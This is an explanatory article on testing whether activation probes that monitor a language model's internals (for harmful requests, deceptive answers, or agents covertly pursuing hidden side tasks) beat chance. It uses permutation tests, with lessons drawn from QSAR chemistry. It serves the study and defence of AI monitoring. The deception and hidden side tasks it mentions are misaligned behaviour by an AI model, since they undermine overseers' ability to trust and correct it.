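# Scrambling labels and inputs to check probes that monitor a model's internals

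## What is an activation probe, and what does scrambling its data test?

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and predicts some property of the text the model is handling, such as whether a user's request is harmful or whether the model's own answer is deceptive. Researchers fit the probe to labeled examples. A high score may mean that the internal state really contains information about the property, or that a flexible classifier found a chance pattern in a small dataset. A scrambling test helps to distinguish these explanations. The researcher shuffles the labels to break any real link between them and the internal states, fits the probe again and checks its new score. Drug chemists have used this test for decades on models that predict how molecules behave, and statisticians call the formal version a permutation test.

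### Activations, layers and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, written h. These numbers are called activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each vector holds 8,192 numbers. Nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers, but for many properties, a weighted sum of all the numbers in a vector is informative. The simplest probe computes only this sum.

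That simplest kind is the linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

Here w is the list of weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. With only two activations, h = (2, 1), weights w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into the probability that the example is positive, here 0.73. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b, while the language model stays unchanged. The usual method is logistic regression, which picks the values that make the known labels as probable as possible. In practice, the computer minimises the total penalty over all the examples, where each example's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the true label. If the example above is positive, its penalty is 0.31; if it is negative,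 its penalty is 1.31.

Anyone building a probe has to choose which layers and tokens to take activations from. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to detect deceptive answers and found that accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and then declined slightly. A layer near the middle is a common choice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used one, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tried scores every token of a prompt and averages the results, whereas *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used only the last token of the prompt, which gives the model's state just before it starts to answer. More elaborate probes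 learn which tokens to weigh, or combine several layers. They can fit noise more easily, so checking them is, if anything, more important.

### From a score to a monitor

A probe becomes a monitor once someone sets a threshold on its score and decides what happens when the score crosses it. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. When the score exceeds the threshold, the system can run a safeguard instead of continuing with its answer. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes are appealing mostly because they need little extra computation. They reuse activations that the model has already computed, whereas a second language model acting as a monitor has to process all the text again. McKenzie and colleagues put the saving in computation at six orders of magnitude.

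A probe's score can also trigger a closer check instead of a refusal. Kramár and colleagues also tested a probe with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold go through, prompts that score above the upper one count as attacks, and the uncertain ones in between go to a language model for a closer look. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

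Monitors can also detect misbehavior by the model rather than the user. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built probes to catch AI agents that pursue a hidden side task while doing the job the user gave them. Across 14 test scenarios, their strongest probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitors given only the agent's actions.

### What the scores mean

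AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The deceptive answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

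*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves an equivalent way to calculate AUROC. If the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn, AUROC is 1 minus the average share of negatives above the threshold. In the example, the shares are 0, 0 and 1/3, which average 1/9 and give 8/9 again. The average includes thresholds so low that no operator would use them, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the one threshold that matters.

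Recall at 1% false positives instead measures the share of target cases a probe catches at a single strict threshold. Given 1,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, the operator sets the threshold so that 10 of the harmless ones exceed it. If 43 of the harmful ones also exceed it, recall is 43%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe for detecting high-stakes conversations had this recall. Their preferred design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data. They concluded that such a probe could not be used alone where false alarms affect users directly, but could work as a first filter.

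The base rate is the share of examples that are positive, so 50 deceptive answers in a set of 1,000 make a base rate of 5%. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets at 50%, but the base rate in real traffic may be very different. On 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, a monitor with 43% recall at a 1% false positive rate flags 430 positives and 10 negatives, so 98% of its flags are right. On a million requests of which one in a thousand is positive, the same monitor flags 430 positives and 9,990 negatives, so only 4% of its flags are right, even though its AUROC and recall are unchanged.

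All of these figures should come from held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit the probe. With 100 labelled examples, a researcher might fit the probe on 80 and score it on the other 20. When data are scarce, five-fold cross-validation repeats this five times, leaving out a different 20 each time, so every example gets a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it.

### Why a perfect fit on the training data proves nothing

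Held-out data matter a great deal for probes because a probe can have far more weights than training examples. Jalal-Kamali's study, which is typical of the smaller ones, used 100 prompts. Llama-3.3-70B asked for clarification instead of answering on 42 of them, and the probe used 8,192 activations per prompt to predict which prompts those were. Fitting 100 labels exactly means solving 100 equations with 8,193 unknowns (the weights and the constant). Those equations have a solution for any set of labels, unless some of the activation vectors are linear combinations of others. A probe could therefore get all 100 labels right on its training data even if a researcher had assigned them by coin toss.

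Collecting more examples solves this problem only slowly. Thomas Cover showed that when balanced labels have nothing to do with the inputs, a perfect linear split of a large sample almost certainly exists if there are more than half as many inputs as examples, and almost certainly does not if there are fewer. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates and extends this result. For 8,192 inputs, the crossover comes at about 16,400 examples. Skewed labels are even easier to fit. When 90% of them are the same, Candès and Sur calculate a crossover at 0.255 inputs per example, or roughly 32,000 examples for this probe. These numbers are rough guides, because the calculation assumes Gaussian inputs and real activations are less regular. A study with a few hundred examples falls far below both.

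Scoring a probe on held-out data gives it no credit for memorising the training examples, but it can still score well by luck. A classifier that guesses by coin toss will get 14 or more of 20 held-out examples right about 6% of the time, so an accuracy of 70% on a test set that small could reflect a real signal or chance.

### The permutation test on six examples

A permutation test checks whether a probe's score could be due to chance. The null hypothesis, which the researcher hopes to rule out, is that the labels are independent of the activations, so that knowing the activations tells you nothing about the label. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) uses the same null hypothesis for classifiers in general. If it is true, and the examples are otherwise interchangeable, then the labels are exchangeable, meaning that any other assignment of the same labels to the examples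 was just as likely as the one in the data. The researcher can therefore shuffle the labels repeatedly and compute the score each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels.

Take six answers, three deceptive and three honest, and a probe that someone fitted earlier on other data, so that its six scores stay put. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six carry the label "deceptive". Sorted by how many of the nine pairs come out in the right order, they look like this:

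| Pairs in the right order | AUROC | Labelings | p-value for this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | 1 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 2 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 3 | 7/20 = 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 3 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| 4 or fewer | 0.44 or less | 10 | 0.65 or more |

If the probe ranks all three deceptive answers above all three honest ones, only the true labeling scores that high, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The p-value is one-sided because only high scores count against the null hypothesis. The probe from the earlier example, which ranks one pair in the wrong order, has a p-value of 0.10.

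With six examples, three of each label, a permutation test can never give a p-value below 0.05, even for a flawless probe. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), which treats permutation tests as tests of exchangeability, gives the general minimum as one divided by the number of orderings of the data. Six examples have 720 orderings, but swapping two examples with the same label changes nothing. Each labeling therefore accounts for 36 orderings, which leaves 20 distinct labelings and a minimum of 1/20. Larger datasets have too many labelings to list, so researchers draw a random sample of them. If they trained the probe on the same data, they also have to retrain it after every shuffle, because training can fit chance patterns in the data.

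The amount of test data greatly affects whether a classifier's accuracy could plausibly be luck. Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, trained a linear classifier on measurements of the brain's cortex to tell patients with Alzheimer's-type dementia from healthy people. After training on 40 brains, it got about 30% of the held-out ones wrong, whether they tested it on 10, 20 or 40 at a time. But the p-value fell from 0.17 with 10 test brains to 0.05 with 20 and 0.007 with 40.

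Jalal-Kamali ran the test on the clarification probe, with 200 shuffles at each layer he examined. He measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which keeps chance at 0.5 even though the classes split 42 to 58. It peaked at 0.87. From layer 16 onward, the score with the real labels was higher than with any of the 200 shuffles, so chance is very unlikely to explain the probe's score.

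### Three questions about validity

Calling a probe valid may mean that its score is better than chance, that the score comes from the property the probe is supposed to detect, or that the score will hold up on new data. Label shuffling tests only whether the score is better than chance. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes it as a test of whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data, but that structure may not be the property the probe is supposed to detect.

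Suppose the deceptive answers in a dataset are longer than the honest ones. A probe could then do well by detecting length. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both length and deception, so we can't tell from a low p-value which of the two the probe was using. Researchers try to address this when they build the dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for length and for the number of messages. McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which wrote their training examples, at first relied on particular words to signal high or low stakes, so they removed samples that a word-counting classifier could sort by terms such as "minor" or "trivial".

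Jalal-Kamali instead trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller model that had read the prompts but written none of the answers. That probe reached 0.72. Much of the signal evidently came from the prompts, some of which were more ambiguous than others. The larger model's internal state accounts for at most the rest.

Golland and Fischl state that the shuffled scores don't show how well the measured error rate will generalise to new data. The test assumes that the sample is representative, and its result applies only to that sample. Deployed monitors often receive data unlike the sample. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to carry over to long ones, and that training directly on long prompts raised costs more than tenfold.

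## What did drug chemists learn from scrambling their data?

Drug chemists have been dealing with too many inputs and too few examples since the 1970s. They build models called QSARs (quantitative structure–activity relationships) to predict how strongly a compound acts, for example how tightly it binds to a protein. The inputs are numbers, called descriptors, that describe the compound's structure. Some are measurements, such as how readily the compound dissolves in oil rather than water. Others come from quantum-chemical calculations or from treating the molecule as a network of atoms and bonds.

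Researchers have to synthesise and test every compound, whereas a computer produces descriptors with almost no effort. *SCRAMBLE’N’GAMBLE* (Lipiński and Szurmak, 2017) describes a typical study as having 20 to several dozen compounds and hundreds or thousands of descriptors. One program it mentions computes about 5,000 descriptors.

Many QSAR models are linear equations, like the linear probe, but they predict a quantity instead of a class. Chemists measure the fit with r². They divide the sum of the squared errors by the sum of the squared deviations of the measured values from their average, then subtract the result from 1. If three compounds have activities of 1, 2 and 3 and the model predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared deviations to 2, so r² is 0.75. A perfect model has an r² of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0.

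### Choosing three descriptors out of 89

An equation with 89 descriptors could fit 21 compounds perfectly whatever their activities, just as a probe with thousands of weights can fit any labels. QSAR modellers therefore keep only a few descriptors. But they usually choose them by searching for the combination that fits best, and when they try many combinations, one can fit well by chance.

If a chemist picks p descriptors in advance and then shuffles the activities of n compounds, the average r² over all possible shuffles is p/(n − 1). With three descriptors and 21 compounds, that is 0.15. If the chemist instead searches 89 descriptors for the best three, there are 113,564 possible sets, and the best of so many equations will fit quite well by luck. When Lipiński and Szurmak ran such a search on 300 shuffled copies of a dataset of 21 steroids, the mean r² was 0.544.

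John Topliss and R. J. Costello published a paper on chance correlations in 1972. In 1979, *Chance factors in studies of quantitative structure-activity relationships*, by Topliss and Edwards, warned that researchers can find chance correlations when they screen too many variables for the number of observations. A reader who sees only the final equation can't tell how many descriptors the chemist tried. The *chance correlation* entry in a glossary from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) gives an example with 15 compounds and 20 random descriptors. The fitted equations used four descriptors on average and had an average r² of 0.81. Four random descriptors chosen in advance would give an average r² of 4/14, or about 0.29.

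### Repeating the search after every shuffle

Shuffling the activities reveals this kind of luck only if the chemist repeats the search each time. Kubinyi (2004), in *Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models*, measured how much difference that makes. He used a standard dataset of 31 compounds and 53 descriptors, which allow 317,682 different equations with up to four descriptors. The best one has three descriptors and an r² of 0.72. Kubinyi ranked the equations by F, the ratio of explained to unexplained variance after an allowance for the number of descriptors. The best equation had an F of 23.27. He then did 1,000 runs of each kind of scrambling:

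| What Kubinyi scrambled | New search each time? | F in 95% of runs | F in 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities shuffled | No | below 6.6 | below 9.9 |
| Activities shuffled | Yes | below 12.3 | below 16.0 |
| Activities replaced by random numbers, or descriptors shuffled or replaced | Yes | below 16.3 | below 21.2 |

An F of 10 looks significant at the 1% level without a new search, but with one it isn't significant even at the 5% level. Kubinyi calls the version without a new search inappropriate, and he's right, because most of the luck comes from the search. The real equation exceeded the 99% limit in every version.

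Kubinyi also varied the number of random descriptors, and the 95% limit for F rose from 13.0 with 30 to 18.1 with 80. He estimated by extrapolation that it would take 120 to 150 random descriptors for the best chance equation to beat the real one more than 5% of the time, so 53 candidates were not too many by this standard.

Yet the same search did badly at predicting new compounds. Kubinyi split the 31 compounds at random into 21 for fitting and 10 for testing, searched for the best equation on the 21, and did this 1,000 times. About 75% of the resulting equations had a q² (the r² from cross-validation that leaves out one compound at a time) above 0.6. But only 1.6% had an r² above 0.6 on the ten test compounds, and about 56% had a negative r², meaning they did worse than predicting the average every time. Elsewhere, Kubinyi counts 56 of the 1,000 equations as above 0.6 on both measures,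 which contradicts the 1.6%. Even 5.6% would be a very poor result for a search whose best equation on the full dataset had passed every scrambling test.

The high q² values are misleading because the chemist chose the descriptors using all the compounds, including the ones later left out. Cross-validation then refits only the coefficients. It would be a fairer test if the chemist repeated the whole descriptor search each time, without the left-out compound.

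### Two levels of chance

Kubinyi's limits were higher when he also tried scrambled or random descriptors. Rücker, Rücker and Meringer (2007) explained why in *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR*. (QSPR is the same method applied to physical and chemical properties.) They combined three versions of the activities (original values, shuffled values or random numbers) with two versions of the descriptors (original values or random numbers). The original activities and original descriptors together gave the real model, and the other combinations gave chance models. They included descriptor selection every time, and varied the number of compounds, the number of candidate descriptors and the number in the final equation.

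For each such setting, the chance models gave two different values for the mean highest r², which is the best r² from each run, averaged over the runs. The value was lower for models that kept the original descriptors, whether the activities were shuffled or random, and higher for models with random descriptors. The values differed because real descriptors correlate with one another. For instance, heavier molecules also tend to have more atoms, more bonds and a larger surface.

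Correlated descriptors offer fewer chances of a lucky fit than independent ones. Suppose each descriptor has a 5% chance of passing a threshold by luck. With 89 independent descriptors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁸⁹, or 99%. If the 89 descriptors instead form ten groups of near-copies, there are only about ten independent chances, and the probability falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Random descriptors are all independent, so they overstate the chance of a lucky fit among real descriptors, which are correlated.

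Rücker and colleagues propose comparing a model's r² with both levels whenever possible. A model may beat both, neither, or only the lower one. The last case is the hardest to interpret, because the model fits better than the real descriptors would typically fit unrelated activities, but no better than an equally large pool of unrelated numbers would. Label shuffling is the natural choice for computing a p-value, because it keeps the descriptors the chemist searched.

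The random-descriptor test is easier for outsiders to run, though. Authors often don't publish the values of all the descriptors they searched, so an outsider can't repeat the search on shuffled activities, but anyone can repeat it with random numbers in place of the descriptors. Rücker and colleagues did this for several recently published equations, and some failed.

### Two sets of steroid models

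Ten years later, Lipiński and Szurmak observed that QSAR studies very often left these tests out. They attributed this partly to the effort of preparing the scrambled data, and released a free program that prepares it. They also worked through several examples to show why the tests matter, including two with steroids and proteins that carry hormones in the blood.

Case I concerns binding to sex-hormone-binding globulin. For 21 steroids from a standard benchmark, Lipiński and Szurmak calculated 3,764 descriptors. They dropped those that hardly varied, and one from each pair with a correlation above 0.90, which left 89. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, then searched for equations with up to three descriptors. Case II uses the same method for corticosteroid-binding globulin, with 21 steroids for fitting, ten for testing and 49 descriptors. Each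 chance level below comes from 300 runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

| | Case I | Case II |
|---|---|---|
| r² of the ten best equations | 0.762–0.811 | 0.863–0.892 |
| Mean highest r², shuffled activities | 0.544 (0.123) | 0.475 (0.105) |
| Mean highest r², random descriptors with the original distributions | 0.656 (0.066) | 0.570 (0.090) |
| Mean highest r², random descriptors with uniform distributions | 0.669 (0.068) | 0.558 (0.098) |
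| r² on new compounds | 0.015–0.322 | 0.255–0.732 |

The gap that Rücker and colleagues found appears in both cases, even though Lipiński and Szurmak had already removed the most strongly correlated descriptors.

In Case I, the best equation had an r² of 0.811, 2.2 standard deviations above the mean for shuffled activities. Lipiński and Szurmak required 2.3 standard deviations, roughly the 99th percentile of a bell curve. The resulting limits are 0.827 for shuffled activities and 0.809 and 0.825 for the two kinds of random descriptors. They conclude that none of the equations did better than chance, although the best one narrowly exceeds the 0.809 limit. Shuffling has the lowest mean but the highest limit because its scores vary most.

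Whether the equations pass also depends on the significance level. At the common 5% level, again assuming a bell curve, the threshold for shuffled activities would be about 0.746, and all ten equations would pass. With 300 runs, Lipiński and Szurmak could have counted how many shuffles reached 0.811 instead of assuming a bell curve.

Cross-validation gave little sign that the ten equations would predict poorly for new steroids. Their q² values ran from 0.613 to 0.706, which some modellers would accept, but random descriptors with uniform distributions reached a mean highest q² of 0.571. Each equation was then tested on the 6 to 12 new steroids similar enough to the original compounds for a prediction, and nine of the ten had an r² below 0.15. The highest r² was still poor, at 0.270 according to the paper's text or 0.322 according to its table, which lists that value for an equation tested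 on eight compounds.

The Case II equations did much better against chance. All ten had an r² more than three standard deviations above the mean for every kind of scrambling. Their descriptors also made more chemical sense. Nine of the ten included the electric charge at one carbon atom, which reflects whether the steroid has a keto or a hydroxyl group there, and chemists can at least relate that to how the molecule might bind.

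Even so, three of the ten equations had an r² well below 0.5 on new compounds. One of them had the best fit (0.892) and the best q² (0.823) of all ten, but its r² on new compounds was 0.365. The equation that predicted new compounds best, with an r² of 0.732, ranked third by fit. Lipiński and Szurmak clearly couldn't choose an equation just by checking that it beat chance.

These external tests are unreliable, since each used only seven or eight compounds. Kubinyi had used 31 steroids and the same protein as in Case II to show how much the choice of test compounds matters. His equation had a single descriptor, the presence of a particular double bond. When he held out compounds 22 to 31, q² was 0.726 and the held-out r² was 0.477. When he held out compounds 13 to 22 instead, q² fell to 0.454 and the held-out r² rose to 0.909. Much of the difference came from one unusual compound, number 31,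 which was in the test set the first time and in the training set the second.

### Where does the cut-off of 0.5 come from?

Many QSAR modellers want a single number that tells them whether a model has passed. Kunal Roy's group proposed one called cRp²:

cRp² = R·√(R² − mean shuffled R²)

Here R² is the real model's r², and R is its square root. By convention, a model passes if cRp² is above 0.5. The best equation in Case I scores 0.901 × √(0.811 − 0.544), or 0.47, so it fails. The best equation in Case II scores 0.61 and passes.

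Lipiński and Szurmak report lower values, 0.339 and 0.546. Their numbers match the formula only if you replace the mean for shuffled activities with the mean for uniform random descriptors. This makes the test stricter. It doesn't change the verdict in either case, but it could for a model closer to the threshold.

The cut-off has no obvious statistical basis. If the shuffled mean is zero, cRp² equals R², so the rule requires an R² above 0.5, meaning that the model explains more than half the variance. The required R² rises with the shuffled mean, to 0.79 at the shuffled mean in Case II and 0.84 at the one in Case I. At a shuffled mean of 0.75, even a perfect model has a cRp² of only 0.5.

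More importantly, the formula doesn't account for how much the shuffled scores vary. To pass, a model must be 2.4 standard deviations above the shuffled mean in Case I and 3.0 in Case II, so the same cut-off allows different rates of false passes in different studies. The formula can also fail a model whose fit is certainly not due to chance. With 10,000 compounds and three descriptors chosen in advance, the shuffled mean would be about 0.0003. A model with an R² of 0.4 would be far outside the range of chance, but its cRp² would be only 0.4 and it would fail. Because the statistic combines how well a model fits with whether the fit could be luck, reporting a p-value and the model's R² separately would be more informative.

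### What regulators ask for

Regulators use QSAR models to judge chemicals that nobody has tested, so they need to tell good models from bad ones. The *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers five principles, one of which calls for appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictive power. The OECD lists label shuffling, which it calls y-scrambling, as an internal validation technique, along with cross-validation and resampling. It recommends several hundred repetitions and expects a "significant difference" between the real model and the shuffled ones, but sets no threshold.

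The guidance also includes a rule of thumb, named after Topliss, that a model should have at least five compounds for every descriptor in it. The Case I equations satisfy this rule, with seven compounds per descriptor. But the rule counts only the descriptors that the search selected, not all 89 that it started with.

The OECD states that internal tests aren't enough to establish how well a model predicts. In principle, that requires testing it on compounds that played no part in building it. The OECD presents this external validation as a supplement to internal tests, since a model that predicts well should also be robust, while a robust model may still predict badly. Lipiński and Szurmak take a similar view of scrambling. They conclude that a model that does no better than chance is very unlikely to be useful, but one that beats chance isn't necessarily useful.

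Regulators have not made the test compulsory. The Joint Research Centre's *QSAR Model Reporting Format (Version 1.2)* (2008), a form from the European Commission's scientific service, has a field for the y-scrambling results and the number of repetitions. Modellers may write "no information available" for anything they can't provide. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), a checklist for regulators, doesn't mention y-scrambling in its section on fit, robustness and predictive power, and refers readers to the 2007 guidance for the science. The framework sets no numerical thresholds, partly because scientists haven't agreed on any.

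The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* warns about data leakage, in which information from the test compounds influences the choice of model and makes its predictions look better than they are. *The New OECD (Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, a presentation by Tcheremenskaia, one of the project's coordinators, lists what assessors should check, including basic statistics such as r² and the standard error, and whether the modellers used cross-validation or resampling. Y-scrambling isn't on the list. The framework's second edition, from 2024, adds a reporting format for results that combine several predictions.

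The updated reporting form still has the y-scrambling field, but a modeller can leave it empty. Sarimveis, Tsiros and Savvas (2024), in *Random Forest Regressor model for zeta potential of engineered nanomaterials*, entered "-NA-" in that field for a model that predicts a measure of the electric charge around tiny particles. They reported a q² of 0.611 and an r² of 0.941 on 18 test materials, and called the model predictive. Good results on new materials are better evidence than a scrambling test, if those materials played no part in building the model. But such a large difference between q² and the test score is unusual, and with so few materials, a scrambling test would have been an easy extra check.

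### How the test can become a ritual

A shuffled r² of about 0.5, as in both steroid cases, means that the search can explain half the variance in activities that have nothing to do with the descriptors. The modeller should look for the cause, which is usually too many descriptors or too few compounds. Whether a real r² of 0.85 is convincing depends on how often the shuffled scores come close to it, which their mean alone doesn't show.

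Some shortcuts change what the test measures. Shuffling only half of the labels, for example, leaves a real pattern in the data. In a balanced set with two classes, about half of the shuffled labels are still correct by chance, so around 75% of all the labels are correct. A classifier trained on them can learn the real pattern and may score almost as well as before on clean test data, because errors that affect both classes equally don't necessarily move the best dividing line.

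The same is true of measured activities. If a chemist shuffles half of them, the new values have a correlation of about 0.5 with the originals, or an r² of about 0.25. Fewer than 1% of Kubinyi's full shuffles had an r² above 0.20 with the original activities. A drop in the score after a partial shuffle suggests the model had learned something from the labels. But the partly shuffled scores don't show what chance alone would produce, so a chemist can't calculate a p-value from them.

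Partly scrambled labels have a legitimate use. Lipiński and Szurmak applied a method from the chemist Svante Wold to the Case II equations. They plotted the r² after each of 25 shuffles against the correlation between the shuffled and original activities. A line through the points, extended to a correlation of zero, estimates the r² that remains when no true information is left. By convention, this r² should be below 0.4, and the corresponding q² below 0.05. But they refitted equations whose descriptors they had already chosen, so this test leaves out the search for descriptors, the flaw Kubinyi had pointed out. Their main test, which repeated the search for each of the 300 shuffles, doesn't have this problem.

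### What carries over to activation probes

The most useful lesson for probes is to repeat every choice that depended on the labels after each shuffle. A linear probe usually takes all the activations at a layer, so there's no search for the best three, but researchers still choose a layer, a token position, a type of probe and how strongly to penalise large weights. Suppose a researcher tests a probe at each of 80 layers on 50 positive and 50 negative examples, and reports the best result. By chance, the AUROC at any one layer varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the layers were independent, the best of the 80 would average about 0.64. Activations at neighbouring layers are similar, so the true average is lower, for the same reason that correlated descriptors lower the chance r². The researcher can estimate it by shuffling the labels many times, refitting the probe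 at every layer each time, and averaging the best scores.

The very high chance levels in chemistry don't carry over directly to probes, because they come from searching for small sets of descriptors and scoring the best set on the same compounds. *The probability of chance correlation using partial least squares* examined a method that, like most probes, combines all the inputs instead of selecting a few. Chance correlations were much rarer than with stepwise selection. They were most common when there were as many descriptors as compounds, and became rarer as the number of descriptors grew far beyond that. With 21 compounds, a cross-validated r² above 0.25 occurred by chance in less than 5% of trials. Having thousands of activations per example is therefore not a problem in itself if the researcher scores the probe on held-out data.

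Testing on held-out data also removes most of the gap between the two levels of chance. If the test examples aren't used to fit the probe or choose its settings, a probe trained on shuffled labels and one trained on random inputs should both average an AUROC of 0.5 on them. The cRp² statistic has no clear meaning for such scores, and there's no reason to adopt its cut-off.

With large datasets, by contrast, almost any model passes. In *scientific (statistical) foundation for Y-RANDOMIZATION in regression analysis*, a post to a statistics mailing list, Kuhn (2010) called randomisation "fairly useless" for judging a model's quality. His QSAR studies had between hundreds and hundreds of thousands of samples, and at that size even a mediocre model is significantly better than a random one. Likewise, a probe with an AUROC of 0.52 on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative test examples is about 3.5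 standard deviations above chance, but it is too weak to be of practical use as a monitor.

Chemists also learned to ask which new compounds a model can handle, a range they call its applicability domain. Lipiński and Szurmak left out test steroids that fell outside it. The operator of a monitor often can't leave out unusual inputs, because users may send any kind of text and an attacker may deliberately choose an unusual kind. External validation is therefore at least as important for probes as for QSAR models, and the test data should come from sources not used for training. Kubinyi's steroids are a reason to use several such sources, because the same model can look excellent or mediocre depending on the test set.

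## Which scrambling scheme keeps which part of the data fixed?

The chemists' two chance levels differed because shuffling the activities left the correlations between descriptors in place, while random descriptors removed them. Any scrambling scheme keeps some parts of the data and breaks others, and its p-value applies only to the parts it breaks. Probe datasets have more parts than a table of compounds. Each example has a label, a vector of activations and a source (a dataset, prompt template or scenario), and it may be one of several turns from the same conversation.

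| Scheme | What it preserves | What it breaks | Null hypothesis | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle labels over all examples | Activations, exact label counts | Links between labels and everything else, including source and length | Labels are independent of the activations | Sources differ in label frequencies, or examples come in related groups |
| Draw each label afresh at random | Activations, label counts on average | The same links, and the exact counts | Labels are independent draws at a fixed base rate | The dataset is small or skewed, so the counts vary a lot |
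| Shuffle labels within each source | Each source's label counts | Links between labels and activations inside a source | Within a source, labels are independent of the activations | A shortcut also works inside sources, or sources contain only one class |
| Swap labels within honest/deceptive pairs | Whatever the two members share, one label of each kind per pair | Which member has which label | Either member was equally likely to be the deceptive one | The members consistently differ in something else, such as length |
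| Relabel each scenario group as a whole | Which examples in a group share a label | The meaning of a label from one group to the next | Labels have no consistent link to the activations across groups | There are few groups, or the same shortcut works in all of them |
| Shuffle each activation over all examples | Labels, each activation's marginal distribution | Links with the labels, and links between activations | Labels and activations are all independent of one another | Activations correlate, as real ones do |
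| Shuffle each activation within each class | Labels, each activation's distribution in each class | Links between activations inside a class | Within a class, activations are independent of one another | The probe can't use those links, or they make its task harder |
| Replace activations with random numbers | Labels, the size of the dataset | Everything about the activations | The real inputs predict no better than noise | Real activations correlate and random ones don't |
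| Shuffle the words of each text | Labels, each text's words | Grammar and phrases | The score doesn't depend on word order | The model reacts to the strangeness of the text |

### Shuffling all the labels

A global shuffle pools all the labels and reassigns them at random. In a typical case, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) used linear probes to predict the probability of each hidden state of a random process from a language model's activations. To rule out that a flexible linear map could fit any target, the researchers shuffled these probabilities among the training examples, refitted the probe with the same settings, and scored it on unshuffled test data. The shuffle kept the labels' marginal distribution (how often each value occurs) and changed only the pairing of labels with activations. Moving whole activation vectors between examples while leaving the labels in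 place would have had the same effect.

Drawing a new random label for each example, unlike shuffling the existing labels, doesn't keep the label counts fixed. With 100 examples and a base rate of 10%, the number of positives has a standard deviation of 3, so one scrambled copy may have 6 positives and the next 14. In a test set of 20 examples at the same base rate, 12% of the draws would contain no positives, and AUROC would be undefined. Shuffling avoids this with no extra work.

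Two schemes can keep the same counts and still lead to different conclusions. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale, with 15 roles at each of five levels. The researchers built the direction by contrasting 30 roles from one end with 30 from the other. The evidence for the ordering was strong when they kept every role's position along this direction and shuffled only the level labels, but weaker when they rebuilt the direction after each shuffle. Rebuilding is the fairer test, for the same reason that chemists have to repeat their descriptor search.

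### Why turns from one conversation must stay together

A permutation test assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every shuffle was as likely as the real labeling. This is usually true of labels on unrelated examples, but usually false of labels on turns or tokens from the same conversation.

Suppose a dataset has three deceptive and three honest conversations of ten turns each, and every turn has the same label as its conversation. Suppose also that the probe detects only how formal the user's language is, which is unrelated to deception and hardly changes within a conversation. There is a 1 in 20 chance that the three deceptive conversations are the three most formal ones, in which case the probe ranks every deceptive turn above every honest one.

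Shuffling labels among the six conversations gives the correct p-value of 0.05. Shuffling the labels of the 60 turns independently gives about 10¹⁷ labelings, and only the real one reaches the observed score. The p-value is then about 10⁻¹⁷, even though the result would occur by chance one time in 20. Nearly all of those labelings mix deceptive and honest turns within a conversation, which could never have happened in this dataset. Shuffling individual tokens makes the problem worse, since one answer may contain hundreds of them.

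*Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes two ways to permute related observations. Whole-block exchangeability allows blocks of related observations to be swapped as units, with the order inside each block unchanged. This suits conversations that each have a single label. Within-block exchangeability allows observations to be swapped only inside their own block, which suits conversations that mix deceptive and honest turns.

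Both remedies leave far fewer labelings. *The Exchangeability Assumption for Permutation Tests of Multiple Regression Models* (Hardin, Quesada and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of eleven students, some of whom took an advanced course. If the students are unrelated, there are 462 ways to assign the course. If they come from eight families, three of which have two students each, there are 30 ways when relatives always make the same choice and 80 when exactly one of each pair took the course.

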